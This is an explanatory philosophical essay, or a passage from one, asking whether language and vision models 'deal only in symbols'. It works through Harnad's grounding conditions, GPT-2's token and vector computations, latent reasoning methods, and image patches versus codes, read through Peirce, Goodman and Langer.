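Newell and Simon, however, said that a symbol system as they defined it closely resembled any general-purpose computer, and ALVINN's van carried several. The computers' arithmetic was also symbolic in the formal sense, like the work of the man with the book of numbers. Someone who says that a neural network is "really" just symbols has to say whether they mean the computer's arithmetic or the network's responses to the road.

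Vera and Simon had themselves allowed for such a choice of description. They thought it almost essential to describe mental events lasting several hundred milliseconds in terms of symbols, but that a language of neurons might be better for events lasting only a few milliseconds. They replied to Touretzky and Pomerleau in 1994, and the exchange remained largely a dispute over definitions.

Each definition suits a different purpose. A broad definition is enough to argue against some supporters of situated action, who had claimed that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representations. If Brooks's robots have states that stand for obstacles, the robots are evidence against that claim, whatever those states are called. A broad definition is much less useful for understanding how the robots differ from a chess program or a person.

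### Keeping the differences

William Clancey made this complaint from the other side of the dispute in *Situated Action* (1993). Clancey, who had built symbolic programs for medical diagnosis, wrote that Vera and Simon's use of "symbol system" lumped vending machines together with cats and people. He thought they were "fighting the last battle", against psychologists who had refused to talk about internal states. He also thought ALVINN's network was clearly not the kind of mechanism Newell and Simon had described in their earlier work on human problem solving.

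Clancey accepted that "symbol" can usefully describe words, smoke signals, neural maps and graphic icons, provided that researchers distinguish how each is structured, how it develops and how it interacts with its surroundings. A neural map of the visual field, for instance, keeps roughly the layout of the scene and grows with the brain, and nobody reads it except a scientist who examines the brain. The word "road" differs in all three ways, because its letters look nothing like a road, children learn it from other people, and people read it.

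The last of these differences was especially important to Clancey. He called something a first-person representation if the agent itself perceives it and takes it to mean something, as a driver does with a road map. A third-person representation is one that an outside observer finds inside the agent, and his example is DNA. A biologist can read DNA as a code, but the organism does not interpret it as meaning anything.

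On this account, ALVINN's hidden units are third-person representations. Pomerleau looked at the weights and concluded that a unit responded to the left edge of the road, but the network never inspected its own units. The ditch episode shows how much can depend on the observer's description. One observer could explain the van's swerve on the way back by saying that the hidden units misrepresented where the road was. Another could explain the same swerve by saying that they correctly represented where the ditch was, but the rest of the network misused this information.

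But Clancey's distinction separates a driver's paper map from both the driver's neurons and the network's units, so it doesn't divide people from machines. He insisted that structures in the brain are different in kind from the symbols that people write, draw and speak, and people don't perceive their own neural maps any more than ALVINN perceived its hidden units. A sceptic who wants to use the distinction against a machine has to show that the machine never does anything like reading the paper map. The machine's use of third-person representations doesn't show this.

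### Hoffmann and the missing ingredient

The broad sense is still in use. Ada Hoffmann's newsletter post *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (2023), which shares its title with Harnad's paper, gives the version she teaches first-year cognitive science students. She says that all representations in the human mind are symbolic, meaning that a representation is never the same thing as what it represents. For example, she can drink a glass of water, but not a glass of the word "water". Pictures are symbols in this sense too, and so are the diffuse patterns of connections in which the brain stores knowledge.

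Hoffmann thinks human thought is symbolic too, so she distinguishes people from language models by grounding, rather than by their use of symbols. In her view, people connect their symbols to the world through sensory, bodily experience, which computers do not have. She includes image generators, which receive the colour of each pixel but have no sense that the things in the picture are things they could touch or encounter.

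Her argument avoids the equivocation in the first speaker's reply about images. It also makes clear that a critic would have to dispute whether grounding requires sensory experience and whether any machine has it. She says robots may be an exception, because they have sensors and can act on the world, but she considers the question far from settled.

ALVINN is a simple example of such a robot. It had a camera and controlled a steering wheel, and its mistakes could drive a van off the road. If grounding only requires causal connections to the world through perception and action, as Vera and Simon thought, then ALVINN's states were grounded, at least for roads. If grounding requires conscious experience, there is little reason to think they were. Hoffmann's phrase "sensory experience" could fit either standard.

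She also says that the lack of grounding helps to explain why chatbots confidently produce misinformation, fall for tricks and fail at common-sense reasoning. But such failures can have other causes, since people with all their senses also confidently repeat falsehoods and fall for tricks. If a text-only model got better at common-sense reasoning, that would also count against her explanation.

### The same sense applies to brains

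The first speaker's definition of "symbol" covers her own eyesight as well as the model's pictures. In this broad sense, a language model does deal entirely in symbols, or nearly so. People give it words and pictures that stand for things, and its internal patterns may also stand for things, even if a single number in them stands for nothing on its own. But if a driver's brain represents the road ahead, the neural activity that represents it is a symbol too. In that case, if handling only symbols ruled out understanding, drivers would not understand roads.

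Brains and computers both do more than represent things. Brains also regulate breathing and run on chemistry, and computers draw power and give off heat. So if she answers that brains do more than represent things, she still has to say which further feature separates them from computers. Hoffmann says it is grounding, and Searle says it is the physical powers of the brain. Either might be right, but each claim needs its own evidence, and anyone can state it without using the word "symbol".

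The sceptic could instead deny that brains work by representing things. Hoffmann notes that one school of thought explains some mental abilities as direct responses to stimuli, without representations, but describes this as a departure from the orthodox view. If all human understanding worked that way, the broad sense of "symbol" would separate people from language models after all. The sceptic would then have to defend a much more controversial theory of the mind than her original remark suggested. She would also have to explain why a hidden unit that responds to the edge of a road represents it, while a neuron that does the same job does not.

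## One sentence in a text-only language model

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, takes in and produces only text, so the claim that it deals entirely in symbols is more plausible than it was for ALVINN, which used a camera. Like ALVINN, GPT-2 is a neural network, but even its smallest version has about 124 million adjustable numbers, compared with about 5,000 in ALVINN's later version. According to *GPT-2 Decoder Language Model*, OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Newer models are far larger but have a similar basic design. This is partly why Cho, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Explainer*, chose GPT-2 for a tool that displays the model's calculations step by step in a web browser.

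### From a sentence to the next token

Before a language model processes the unfinished sentence "The capital of France is", a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. Engineers build such a vocabulary by starting with single characters and repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbours, so common words end up as single tokens and rare words stay in pieces. Each of the five words in this sentence becomes one token, which the tokenizer replaces with its number in the vocabulary. "The" is number 464. *How Transformers and LLMs Actually Work* uses the same example and adds that the number carries no meaning on its own.

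The network never receives the letters. In an example from teaching slides by LUMS (2026), a university in Lahore, "strawberry" reaches a model as two tokens, "straw" and "berry". The model can easily miscount the r's because it doesn't get the ten individual letters.

The network looks up each token number in a table with 50,257 rows and 768 columns. Row 464 is the embedding of "The", a vector of 768 numbers learned in training. The table holds about 38.6 million numbers, nearly a third of the model's parameters. The network also adds a vector for each token's position, because otherwise "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would give it the same three vectors.

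The five vectors then go through 12 layers, each with two parts. The first part, attention, brings in information from other positions. At every position, the network computes three shorter vectors, called a query, a key and a value. To update the vector at "is", it takes the query at "is" and the key at each position so far, multiplies them number by number and adds up the products. This operation is called a dot product. A larger dot product gives that position a larger weight:

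w_j = exp(q · k_j / √d) / Σ_i exp(q · k_i / √d)

Here q is the query, k_j is the key at position j, and d is the number of entries in each of these vectors, which is 64 in GPT-2. The weights add up to 1, and the network uses them to average the value vectors, so if "France" has a weight of 0.6, its value vector makes up 60% of the average. Every layer does this 12 times in parallel, with different queries, keys and values, and adds the combined result to the vector at "is".

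In the second part of the layer, the network expands the vector at each position to 3,072 numbers, adjusts them, shrinks the result back to 768 and adds that to the vector as well. The vector at "is" starts out the same in any sentence with "is" in fifth place, but after 12 layers it depends on all five words.

The network takes the dot product of this final vector with every row of the embedding table, which gives 50,257 scores. It converts the scores into probabilities, and the program draws the next token at random according to them. Before the conversion, the program divides the scores by a setting called temperature. If "Paris" scores one point more than "Lyon", it is 2.7 times as likely at a temperature of 1 and 7.4 times as likely at 0.5. Cho and colleagues note that temperature only changes these probabilities, though people sometimes mistake it for a creativity control. If the program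 draws "Paris", it adds the token to the text and runs the network again for the next one.

### Renumbering the vocabulary

Nothing in this procedure depends on how large a token's number is. The number only picks out a row of a table, and a small example makes this exact. *Understanding Transformers Using A Minimal Example* describes a toy model with 19 tokens, including "sour" (4), "apple" (7), "tastes" (14) and "lemon" (16). Suppose someone makes three changes to it:

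1. In the vocabulary list, "lemon" becomes number 7 and "apple" becomes number 16.
2. In the embedding table, rows 7 and 16 change places.
3. In the output table, which produces the scores, the entries for 7 and 16 change places.

The words "lemon tastes" used to enter the network as 16, 14 and now enter as 7, 14. But row 7 now holds the numbers that row 16 held before, so the network receives the same two vectors, does the same calculations and gives "sour" the same score. If the person had stopped after the first change, the model would have continued sentences about lemons as if they were about apples.

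There are about 120 quadrillion ways to number the toy model's 19 tokens, and the model behaves the same under all of them as long as its tables are reordered to match. GPT-2 uses a single table for both input and output, so only that table needs reordering.

*Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sahasrabudhe, 2025) states the result as a general lemma and explains that the layers between the tables are "token-id agnostic". *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) proves it as part of a larger theorem about changes to a model's parameters that do not affect its behaviour. If E is the embedding table, F is the output table and P is a matrix that reorders the vocabulary, replacing E with PᵀE and F with FP changes only the labels.

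Token numbers are therefore arbitrary marks, like the "N" for a knight in chess notation. It doesn't follow that a system that uses them understands nothing. If all English speakers swapped the words "lemon" and "apple", and changed every book and menu to match, they would know as much about fruit as they did before. Any sign whose meaning is conventional would pass the renumbering test.

### Why the vectors are not labels of the same kind

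Suppose instead that someone swaps the embeddings of "lemon" and "apple" in the toy model and changes nothing else. The model then treats each word as it used to treat the other, because the embeddings hold part of what it learned about how the words behave. In *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room*, Chalmers (1992) similarly argued that a neural network would stop working properly if someone exchanged its patterns for "elephant" and "dog", and that adjusting the weights to compensate would disturb its other patterns.

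The theorem by Wolanowsky and colleagues adds a qualification. In GPT-2, the 768 places within the vectors could be reordered without changing the output, provided that every embedding was reordered the same way and all 12 layers were adjusted to match. Attention allows even more freedom, since doubling every number in the queries and halving every number in the keys leaves the dot products, and so the attention weights, unchanged. Many different lists of numbers could therefore serve as the vector for "lemon". But these changes affect all the vectors together, much as a map of Europe can be printed with south at the top but would be wrong if only Paris and Rome were swapped.

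The arrangement of the vectors also affects learning. *Generalization properties of the token perceptron* (2026) analyses a much simpler model with a fixed embedding table. In that model, the learning problem depends on the vectors' positions relative to one another and not on how the tokens are numbered, so it can differ between two vocabularies with the same number of tokens and the same vector length.

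### Harnad's conditions at three levels

Whether GPT-2 is a symbol system depends on which part is meant. The table applies Harnad's eight conditions to the tokens, the vectors between input and output, and the machine code that carries out the arithmetic.

| Condition | Tokens | Vectors | Machine code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Arbitrary marks | Yes | Not one by one | Yes |
| 2. Explicit rules | For splitting text, not for continuing it | None about words or things | Yes |
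| 3. Rules that are themselves marks | Only for splitting text | No | Yes |
| 4. Shape alone matters | Yes, when the network looks up a row | Only numerical values matter, but they are not arbitrary | Yes |
| 5. Combination by rule | Strings form without a written grammar | Adding and averaging | Yes |
| 6. Atomic marks | Yes | No clear candidates | Yes, the bits |
| 7. Composite strings | Yes | No general scheme known | Yes |
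| 8. Systematic interpretation | For most sentences, not for every fragment | Partial | Yes, as arithmetic |

Tokens are the part of GPT-2 that looks most like symbols. They are arbitrary marks in strings that people can read, but they don't form a complete symbol system because they lack rules of their own. The tokenizer has explicit rules for building tokens out of characters, but the model connects "The capital of France is" with "Paris" through its 12 layers of arithmetic rather than through a written rule like one in Searle's rulebook.

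The vectors fit Harnad's definition least well. He wrote in 1990 that neural networks fail conditions 7 and 8, because their connections do not split and recombine according to a formal syntax that can be interpreted systematically. His claim may be too strong for large language models, some of which may have developed mechanisms that resemble variables. But nobody has found a formal syntax that covers everything the vectors do.

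The machine code meets all eight conditions. Its bits are arbitrary, its instructions are explicit, and the computer stores those instructions as bits too. A talk on the website of the conference organiser AI Engineer describes a spreadsheet that implements the smallest GPT-2 using ordinary Excel functions. Anyone could work through the formulas by hand, like the man with the book of numbers, though each new token would take about 124 million multiplications, or nearly four years at one a second.

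At this level, however, the interpretation that satisfies condition 8 is about numbers. One string of bits means 0.37 and another means "multiply", and none of the formulas is about France. Weather-forecasting programs meet the conditions in the same way. Whether a model meets them can even depend on how engineers build the machine. Harnad mentions Paul Kube's suggestion that conditions 2 and 3 may be too strict, since they could exclude some Turing machines. If engineers wired GPT-2's weights permanently into a chip, its rules would no longer be rewritable marks, so it would fail condition 3 even though it would still produce the same text.

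### Harnad on vector algebra

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière say that language models don't manipulate symbols in the traditional sense, because they turn input into output through a series of learned operations on vectors. They think Harnad's problem remains, since one can still ask whether the vectors of a model that learned only from text are ever about dogs or rainstorms.

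In his blog post *Vector Grounding?*, Harnad rejects the contrast between vectors and symbols, replying that the symbols of vector algebra are symbols too. Their shapes are arbitrary and "might as well have been 0's and 1's", and a person can follow the recipe for manipulating them without understanding what they mean.

This is consistent with his 1990 paper, which classed neural networks as nonsymbolic but distinguished a network from a computer simulation of one. Harnad wrote that a computer can simulate the properties of silicon, but those are not properties of computation. *Symbol Grounding is an Empirical Problem* (1993) considers a network that takes in and produces symbols and exists only as a simulation on a computer. Harnad thought it would probably fit the definition of a symbol system, though an ungrounded one. GPT-2 is such a network, so by his account it is probably symbolic,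 even though a network as such is not.

This consistency requires the second verdict to rest on the machine code. The numerals have arbitrary shapes, since a computer can store 0.37 in binary and a person can write it in decimal without changing the result of the calculation. The quantity is not arbitrary in this way, because changing 0.37 to 0.73 in the embedding of "lemon" would alter the results of later steps. Harnad is right that the computer manipulates numerals without regard to meaning, but that leaves open whether the quantities they record have any content. His own comparison with silicon gives a reason not to infer the properties of a simulated thing from those of the computer that simulates it.

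He could answer that GPT-2 contains no real network, only a computer simulating one. That answer works well for a simulated storm, which doesn't make anyone wet. It is weaker here because a simulated network produces the same text as a physical one would.

His main objection to language models doesn't depend on whether they count as symbol systems. In *Vector Grounding?* he says that around 1,000 words grounded directly in perception and action would be enough to define all the others in a dictionary, but a text-only model has none. If engineers built GPT-2 out of physical units, it might stop being a symbol system by his definition, but he would still call it ungrounded.

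Wolfgang Stegemann, commenting on the post by Coelho Mollo and Millière, considers the difference between symbols and vectors irrelevant. He argues that in both cases meaning comes from the people who write the training text, set the training goals and interpret the output. For a sceptic who holds this view, the premise that models handle only symbols adds nothing to the case against machine understanding, which has to rest on a theory of meaning.

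### Below the level of the symbol

Another answer to Harnad predates his paper. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) observed that the items used in traditional AI were symbols in two senses, because they referred to things in the world and programs manipulated them directly. In a neural network, these two roles are separate. The program operates on the activity of single units, which Smolensky called subsymbols, while concepts correspond to patterns across many units.

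His example is a network that learned the past tenses of English verbs. It represented "go" as a large pattern over fine details of sound, rather than as a single item. A detail might be a rounded sound between a sound made at the front of the mouth and one made at the back, and each detail also belonged to the patterns of other words. These patterns are vectors, which can lie close together or far apart, unlike symbolic tokens. How a network treats a new word depends largely on which known words lie close to it.

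Smolensky pointed out that when an ordinary computer program simulates a network, the program's symbols stand for activity values and connection strengths, not for the concepts people use when they think about the task. Harnad and Smolensky can therefore agree on every fact about GPT-2's machine code, but they differ over whether that is the level of description that matters.

Smolensky also made the riskier claim that intuitive thought has no complete, formal and precise description at the level of concepts. The corresponding claim about GPT-2 would be false if exact rules about countries, capitals and everything else it writes about could predict all of its probabilities. Nobody has found such rules, but a more limited set might still describe parts of the model well.

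Chalmers used the same division against Searle, distinguishing computational tokens, the smallest items a program operates on, from representations, the items that carry meaning if anything does. In a traditional program they coincide, so ELEPHANT is both. Although ELEPHANT is itself a pattern of bits inside the computer, Chalmers argued that its bits always move together as a block and that any other pattern would work as well, whereas each unit in a network's pattern has its own effect. In GPT-2, the number 464 behaves like ELEPHANT, while the 768 numbers in row 464 enter the arithmetic separately.

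In a footnote, he wrote that an argument much like the first speaker's was persuasive because it used "symbol" for both computational tokens and representations. The patterns in a network may mean something even though the individual numbers that form them do not.

Chalmers proposed replacing Searle's claim that form is never enough for content with a narrower principle, that manipulating items by rule is never enough to give those same items meaning. This principle would apply to the characters in the Chinese room but not to brains. Neurons fire according to the signals they receive, without regard to meaning, yet people understand things.

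That answers an argument against machine understanding but is not an argument for it. Even a list of random numbers has more internal structure than a single mark, so a vector's structure has to reflect something about lemons or Paris. Even then, a sceptic can ask why that amounts to meaning. Chalmers himself called it a mystery how meaning could arise from lower-level processes, in brains as well as computers.

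### Do embeddings supply the missing semantics?

Robert Wright, the journalist who wrote the 2024 Nonzero article, goes further and argues that a model's vectors are the semantics that Searle said computers lacked. He illustrates this with a graph that plots animals by deadliness and speed. A rattlesnake might be at (8, 3), a scorpion at (5, 2) and a tiger at (10, 10), which puts the rattlesnake about 3 units from the scorpion and 7 from the tiger. Language models place words in a similar space with far more dimensions, where "shoe" is closer to "boot" than to "tree". Wright compares the vector for "tiger" to whatever structure in a person's brain records that tigers have stripes, run fast and kill large animals. He says Searle's rulebook had no such map between the incoming and outgoing characters.

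The embedding table alone is a poor candidate for this map. The word "bank" has the same row whether it concerns rivers or money, so the later layers have to use the surrounding words to separate the two meanings. A model can even do without a stable table. *Lexinvariant Language Models* (2023) describes a model that gives each token a random vector, which stays the same throughout one sequence of text and changes in the next. Such a vector can't store anything about tigers, so the model has to infer a token's role from how it occurs in that sequence. Wright's argument is stronger if it covers the vectors in all the layers.

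In the comments at Nonzero, one reader objected that "map of semantic space" was only a label, and that Wright still had to show that models do more than apply patterns. The reader added that people's writing reflects their understanding, so a system that follows the patterns in that writing will produce sensible text whether or not it understands anything. Wright told another critic that his claim was narrower. He said that Searle had made the semantic representation of symbols a condition of understanding, that models have a way of representing symbols semantically, and that this is one element of understanding.

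The complaint about labelling is only partly fair. Anyone can measure the distances between a model's vectors, and they reflect similarities in meaning that nobody programmed in. But the distances relate words only to other words. They are like a map that shows the exact distances between European cities but has no names on it. Only someone who already knew some European geography could find Paris on that map.

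Perhaps only one way of naming the cities would fit all the distances. Harnad argued in 1993 that even a provably unique interpretation would not solve his problem, because an outsider would still have to make it. Philosophers who think that states get their meaning from their relations to one another would reject this, and could accept a rich enough map as meaning. Wright, who does not rely on their theory, grants that a strict critic could demand a link to real apples, and answers that models with image recognition have one.

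### Reasoning without writing words

GPT-2 computes with vectors between one token and the next. Many later models solve hard problems by writing out intermediate steps before they answer, a method called chain-of-thought reasoning. For each token in those steps, the program reduces the final vector to a single choice from the vocabulary. With GPT-2's vocabulary, that choice can record less than 16 bits of information. The next run of the network can still use vectors from earlier positions, but in an ordinary model the text so far determines all of them. A second copy of the model could therefore continue from the same point if given that text.

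Some newer methods skip the choice of token during reasoning. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) describes a model that, after a marker opens the reasoning, feeds its vector straight back in as the input for the next position. It does this several times before a second marker closes the reasoning, then begins its answer in words. *Multimodal Continuous Reasoning via Asymmetric Mutual Variational Learning* (2026) mentions a forerunner, in which researchers added dummy tokens before the answer so the network could do more calculation.

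According to *Thinking Without Words* (2026), a 2025 method called Coconut trains a model to do this by replacing more and more of its written steps with vectors. Another 2025 method, CODI, trains the model to match its vector reasoning to its written reasoning. Related "soft" methods feed in a blend of embeddings, such as 60% "lemon" and 40% "orange". No token in the vocabulary has that vector. A survey, *The Latent Space* (2026), reports that reasoning in vectors can be much more compact than written reasoning and can let a model explore several solutions at once.

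If "symbols" means tokens, these models do not deal entirely in symbols. Their intermediate steps contain no tokens, so the renumbering test has nothing to renumber there. They differ from GPT-2 only in degree, though, because GPT-2 also computes with vectors until it has to produce a token. The machine code is as symbolic as before, and Harnad's objection still applies because the new method adds no link to lemons or to Paris.

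The gains in efficiency may not depend on vectors, either. *Thinking Without Words* proposes a method with similar savings that keeps every step in discrete tokens. It is also uncertain how much reasoning the vectors carry. *MUX* (2026), which trains a model to compress written reasoning into vectors, cites findings that some earlier methods often take shortcuts. Methods that tie each vector to particular written steps reduce this problem, but make it harder for the model to keep several possibilities open. Researchers can examine a vector by finding the closest words in the model's vocabulary, as GPT-2 does at its final step. Readable words close to a vector are better evidence of an intermediate step than the name "continuous thought", but a researcher still has to interpret them.

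## One photograph in a model that takes images

In the opening dialogue, the second speaker said that images had made the first speaker's complaint out of date, and the first speaker replied that images are symbols too. Both were thinking of photographs as people see them, but a network receives numbers. Suppose someone sends a model a photograph of a ginger cat on a grey sofa. Developers of current open models have published two ways to convert it. Some models turn the pixels into vectors of numbers that can vary continuously. Others replace the picture with code numbers from a fixed list, much as a tokenizer does with text.

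### From pixels to vectors

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, took the kind of network that had worked for text and gave it pictures, changing as little as they could. With the picture size that *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023) reports for their network, the procedure is:

1. The program scales the photograph to 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has three numbers, one each for its red, green and blue light.
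2. It cuts the picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, called patches. There are 14 rows of 14 patches, or 196 in all.
3. It writes each patch out as a list of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers.
4. The network multiplies this list by a grid of numbers that it learned in training, and adds a vector for the patch's position.

Each patch vector is z = xE + p, where x is the list of 768 brightness values, E is the learned grid and p is the position vector. In the smallest version of the network, z also has 768 entries, as does a GPT-2 embedding. The later layers handle the 196 patch vectors much as they would words.

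A model that takes text looks up each token's vector in a table. A table of all possible image patches would be too large, because if each of the 768 numbers in a patch can take 256 levels, the number of possible patches has 1,850 digits. The network therefore has to calculate a vector for each patch it receives.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) shows that this method is still in use. Most Gemma 4 models pass the patches through a separate network, called a vision encoder, before the language model receives them, but the 12-billion-parameter version does not. It multiplies each patch of 48 by 48 pixels, or 6,912 numbers, by a single grid of numbers. It cuts sound into 40-millisecond pieces of 640 numbers each and treats them similarly.

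The language model then has to do the encoder's work itself. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) compared this model's vectors for a picture with no caption, with the right caption and with 60 wrong ones. The early layers built up a description of the picture before the captions had much effect on it, and words and picture began to mix only in the middle layers. In a second model, Inkling-Small, words and picture stayed almost completely separate until the tenth layer, and the captions affected the description of the picture only slightly after that.

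### From pixels to codes

Apertus 1.5, a family of open models from a group of Swiss institutions, uses the other method. A separate program divides the picture into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and replaces each block with one of 131,072 codes (Xu, Turki and colleagues, *Apertus 1.5*, 2026). A photograph of 512 by 512 pixels becomes 32 rows of 32 codes, or 1,024 in all, plus markers for the start and end of the picture and the end of each row.

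*Decoupling Vision and Language* (2026) gives the usual rule for choosing a code:

i* = arg min_k ‖z − c_k‖

Here z is a vector that the program computes for one piece of the picture, and c_k is entry number k in a stored list of vectors, called a codebook. The program measures the distance from z to every entry and picks the nearest. In Apertus, the language model receives only the number of the chosen entry.

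OpenAI's first DALL·E, which generated pictures from captions, used a smaller codebook. Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021) turned a picture of 256 by 256 pixels into 1,024 codes from a list of 8,192 in *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*. The main features were usually still recognisable in pictures rebuilt from the codes, but the texture of a cat's fur or the writing on a shopfront was sometimes lost. Some loss is unavoidable because a block of 16 by 16 pixels takes 6,144 bits to store in ordinary colour, while one of Apertus's codes takes 17.

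The codebook's vectors record which blocks look alike, but Apertus's language model doesn't receive those vectors. Each code has its own row in the model's embedding table, and the developers filled the new rows with random numbers before training, so when training began, the codes for two nearly identical patches of fur were as unrelated as any other two codes. Xu and colleagues compare a picture in this form to "a text document in a language it has not seen before".

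Developers have not settled on one method. *LongCat-Next* (2026) also turns pictures into codes and argues that good codes should keep whatever a model needs to answer questions about the picture.

### The small-change test

A small change to the input shows how the two methods differ. Suppose one pixel on the cat's ear becomes brighter by one step on a scale from 0 to 255, which slightly raises three of the 768 numbers in its patch. If the program stores brightness as a fraction between 0 and 1, the patch vector changes by the sum of three rows of E, divided by 255. The new vector is very close to the old one, and brightening the pixel by two steps would move the vector exactly twice as far.

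Adding one to a token number gives the number of a different piece of text. In GPT-2, "The" is number 464, and its meaning does not help to predict which piece of text is number 465. Number 466 is no further from "The" in meaning than number 465 is.

The test is a little less clear-cut in some current models. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) adapts the method of Gemma 4 12B, first rescaling the numbers in each patch to a standard average and spread. This magnifies a single brighter pixel in a patch of perfectly even grey, but the result hardly changes in a patch with any texture, such as fur.

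With codes, brightening the pixel usually has no effect, because the nearest codebook entry stays the same. Occasionally the vector for a block lies almost halfway between two entries, and then a tiny difference gives a different code, whose number may be thousands away. These near-ties are common enough to cause practical trouble. Xu and colleagues found that calculating in a less precise number format would change 7% of the codes, or about 72 of the 1,024 in a photograph, even with no change to the photograph.

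Consecutive code numbers, like consecutive token numbers, need not stand for similar things, so code 70,001 need not look anything like code 70,000. The renumbering test from the GPT-2 example also gives the same result for codes as for words. Someone could shuffle the codebook and reorder the embedding table to match without changing the model's answers.

Brightness levels don't allow this. Suppose someone shuffled the 256 levels, so that every pixel at level 100 moved to 31, every pixel at 101 to 240, and so on. No change to E would restore the old patch vectors, because multiplying by a fixed grid cannot undo an arbitrary shuffle. The one exception is a photographic negative, which swaps each level with its opposite. Reversing the signs in E and adjusting p would undo that.

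Brightness in a digital photograph is *discrete*, meaning that it comes in separate steps, but it isn't *arbitrary*, because neighbouring steps stand for neighbouring amounts of light. A ruler marked only in whole millimetres is discrete in the same way, yet its marks correspond to length in a way that the word "long" does not. Image codes, by contrast, are both discrete and arbitrary.

Pixels can be arbitrary too. *How is a text like an image?*, a 2022 post on the New Savanna blog, imagines giving every word its own random colour and turning each text into a string of coloured pixels. A model trained on these strings could continue them just as a language model continues text, though a slightly different shade of blue might mean an unrelated word. The post concludes that such models would exchange meaningless strings, and that ordinary language models do the same. That conclusion goes too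 far, since anyone with the colour key could read the strings. The example does show that calling something a pixel doesn't settle whether it works like brightness or like a word.

### Peirce: likeness, connection and convention

Whether the photograph counts as a symbol depends on which philosopher's categories we use. In *Collected Papers of Charles Sanders Peirce*, Peirce divided signs by what connects them to their objects. An *icon* refers to its object through qualities of its own, such as a likeness. An *index* refers to its object because the object really affects it, as the wind turns a weathercock. A *symbol* is a conventional sign, as most words are.

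Peirce considered every picture an icon, but he thought the likeness in a photograph had a special cause. The circumstances in which it was taken had "physically forced" it "to correspond point by point to nature", which in that respect made it a sign by physical connection. The photograph of the cat is therefore both an icon and an index. It is not a symbol in the sense of a conventional sign, though someone could make it one by using it as the emblem of a cat shelter.

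The patch vectors are still physically connected to the cat, because light from the cat affected the camera and fixed arithmetic turned the camera's readings into the vectors. The vectors don't look like a cat, but Peirce allowed for icons that resemble their objects only in the relations between their parts, as many diagrams do. Here, the differences between light and dark fur become differences between vectors.

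The codes also keep the causal connection to the cat, since a different cat would have produced different codes. Their arrangement in rows preserves the layout of the scene, so the whole grid is still partly an icon. A single code is more like a word, because only the codebook links number 70,000 to a certain texture. Its form is conventional, but it also has a physical cause, like the digits on an electronic thermometer.

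According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce's Theory of Signs*, Peirce held that a sign signifies only when something interprets it. The person who took the photograph easily meets this condition. Peirce reserved the word "sign" for cases in which the interpretation is mental. He imagined a sunflower that, by turning towards the sun, became able to reproduce another sunflower that turned in the same way. He thought it would represent the sun without being a sign in this strict sense. To say that the patch vectors are icons *for the model*, one must first decide whether the model is more like the photographer or the sunflower. Peirce's categories can't settle that question, because applying them already requires an answer.

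### Goodman and Langer: symbols that are not like words

Goodman, who counted pictures as symbols, separated them from other kinds by asking how close they come to what he called a *notation*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a notation has to meet five conditions. Two concern the marks themselves:

- Each mark belongs to no more than one character. Nothing is both an "a" and a "d".
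- It is always possible, in principle, to tell which character a mark belongs to.

The other three concern what the characters stand for:

- No character is ambiguous.
- No two characters have any of their objects in common.
- It is always possible, in principle, to tell which character an object falls under.

Standard musical scores come close to meeting all five. English meets the first two, since its alphabet consists of separate letters, but fails the others. "Cape" can mean a piece of land or a piece of clothing, and some people are both a "man" and a "doctor". Pictures fail even the first two. In a painting, even the smallest difference in shade could matter, and there could be another shade between any two. Goodman called such systems dense, and the encyclopedia compares them to measuring instruments with a needle instead of a digital display.

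A printed photograph of the cat is dense in this way, but its digital file is not. Each colour of each pixel has exactly one of 256 levels, so the file meets Goodman's first two conditions. Image codes also meet them. So do stored patch vectors, because each entry has a limited number of digits. But the network adds and multiplies the values instead of treating each possible value as a separate character, so close values have similar effects, like close positions of a needle on a dial.

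None of the three meets all of Goodman's conditions on what characters stand for. The same code might come from ginger fur in one photograph and an orange carpet in another, just as "cape" can mean a cloak or a headland, so the codes are about as close to a notation as English is. But Goodman already counted the painting as a symbol, so meeting more of his conditions makes something a different kind of symbol rather than more of a symbol.

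Goodman's teacher Susanne Langer had a different reason for calling pictures symbols. She thought the usual definition of "symbol" was faulty because it excluded works of art. In her view, as The Philosophers' Magazine's *In the fundamental notion of symbolization* describes it, philosophers had generally identified reason with the logic of language, and then had to explain art, ritual and myth or explain them away. Langer held that these have an orderly form of their own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Susanne Langer* (2026), she called language and mathematics *discursive* and art, ritual and dream *presentational*, meaning that they show something without stating it.

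A review collected in the blog post *reviews of new key* (2014) says that Langer's discursive symbols have a fixed vocabulary and syntax and can be translated. Image codes have a fixed vocabulary of 131,072 items, but they have little syntax beyond the row markers, and no dictionary translates one code into others. *Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) treats such codes as a kind of language. This suits the way a network predicts them one after another, but it would be misleading if it suggested that the codes state anything.

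Langer's argument also supports the first speaker less than it seems to. It was mainly about expressive forms such as painting and music, so it doesn't obviously cover a snapshot that someone takes to show the vet. Langer also widened the meaning of "symbol" because she thought symbols were central to human mental life. A sceptic who uses her definition to argue that handling symbols falls short of understanding reverses her view.

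| Question | Printed photograph | Patch vectors | Image codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the cat physically affect it? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it resemble the cat? | Yes | In the relations between values | In the layout of the grid |
| Does a single item depend on an arbitrary rule? | No | Only in how the computer writes numbers | Yes |
| Does it consist of separate characters? | No | In storage, but not in the network's arithmetic | Yes |
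| Does each character have one meaning? | No | No | No |
| Does it have a fixed vocabulary? | No | No | Yes |

### The same sentence, typed and photographed

The picture could also show words instead of a cat. If someone types "The capital of France is", the network gets five token numbers. If they send a screenshot of the same words to a model like Gemma 4, it gets patches, and every number in them varies smoothly with the brightness of the screen.

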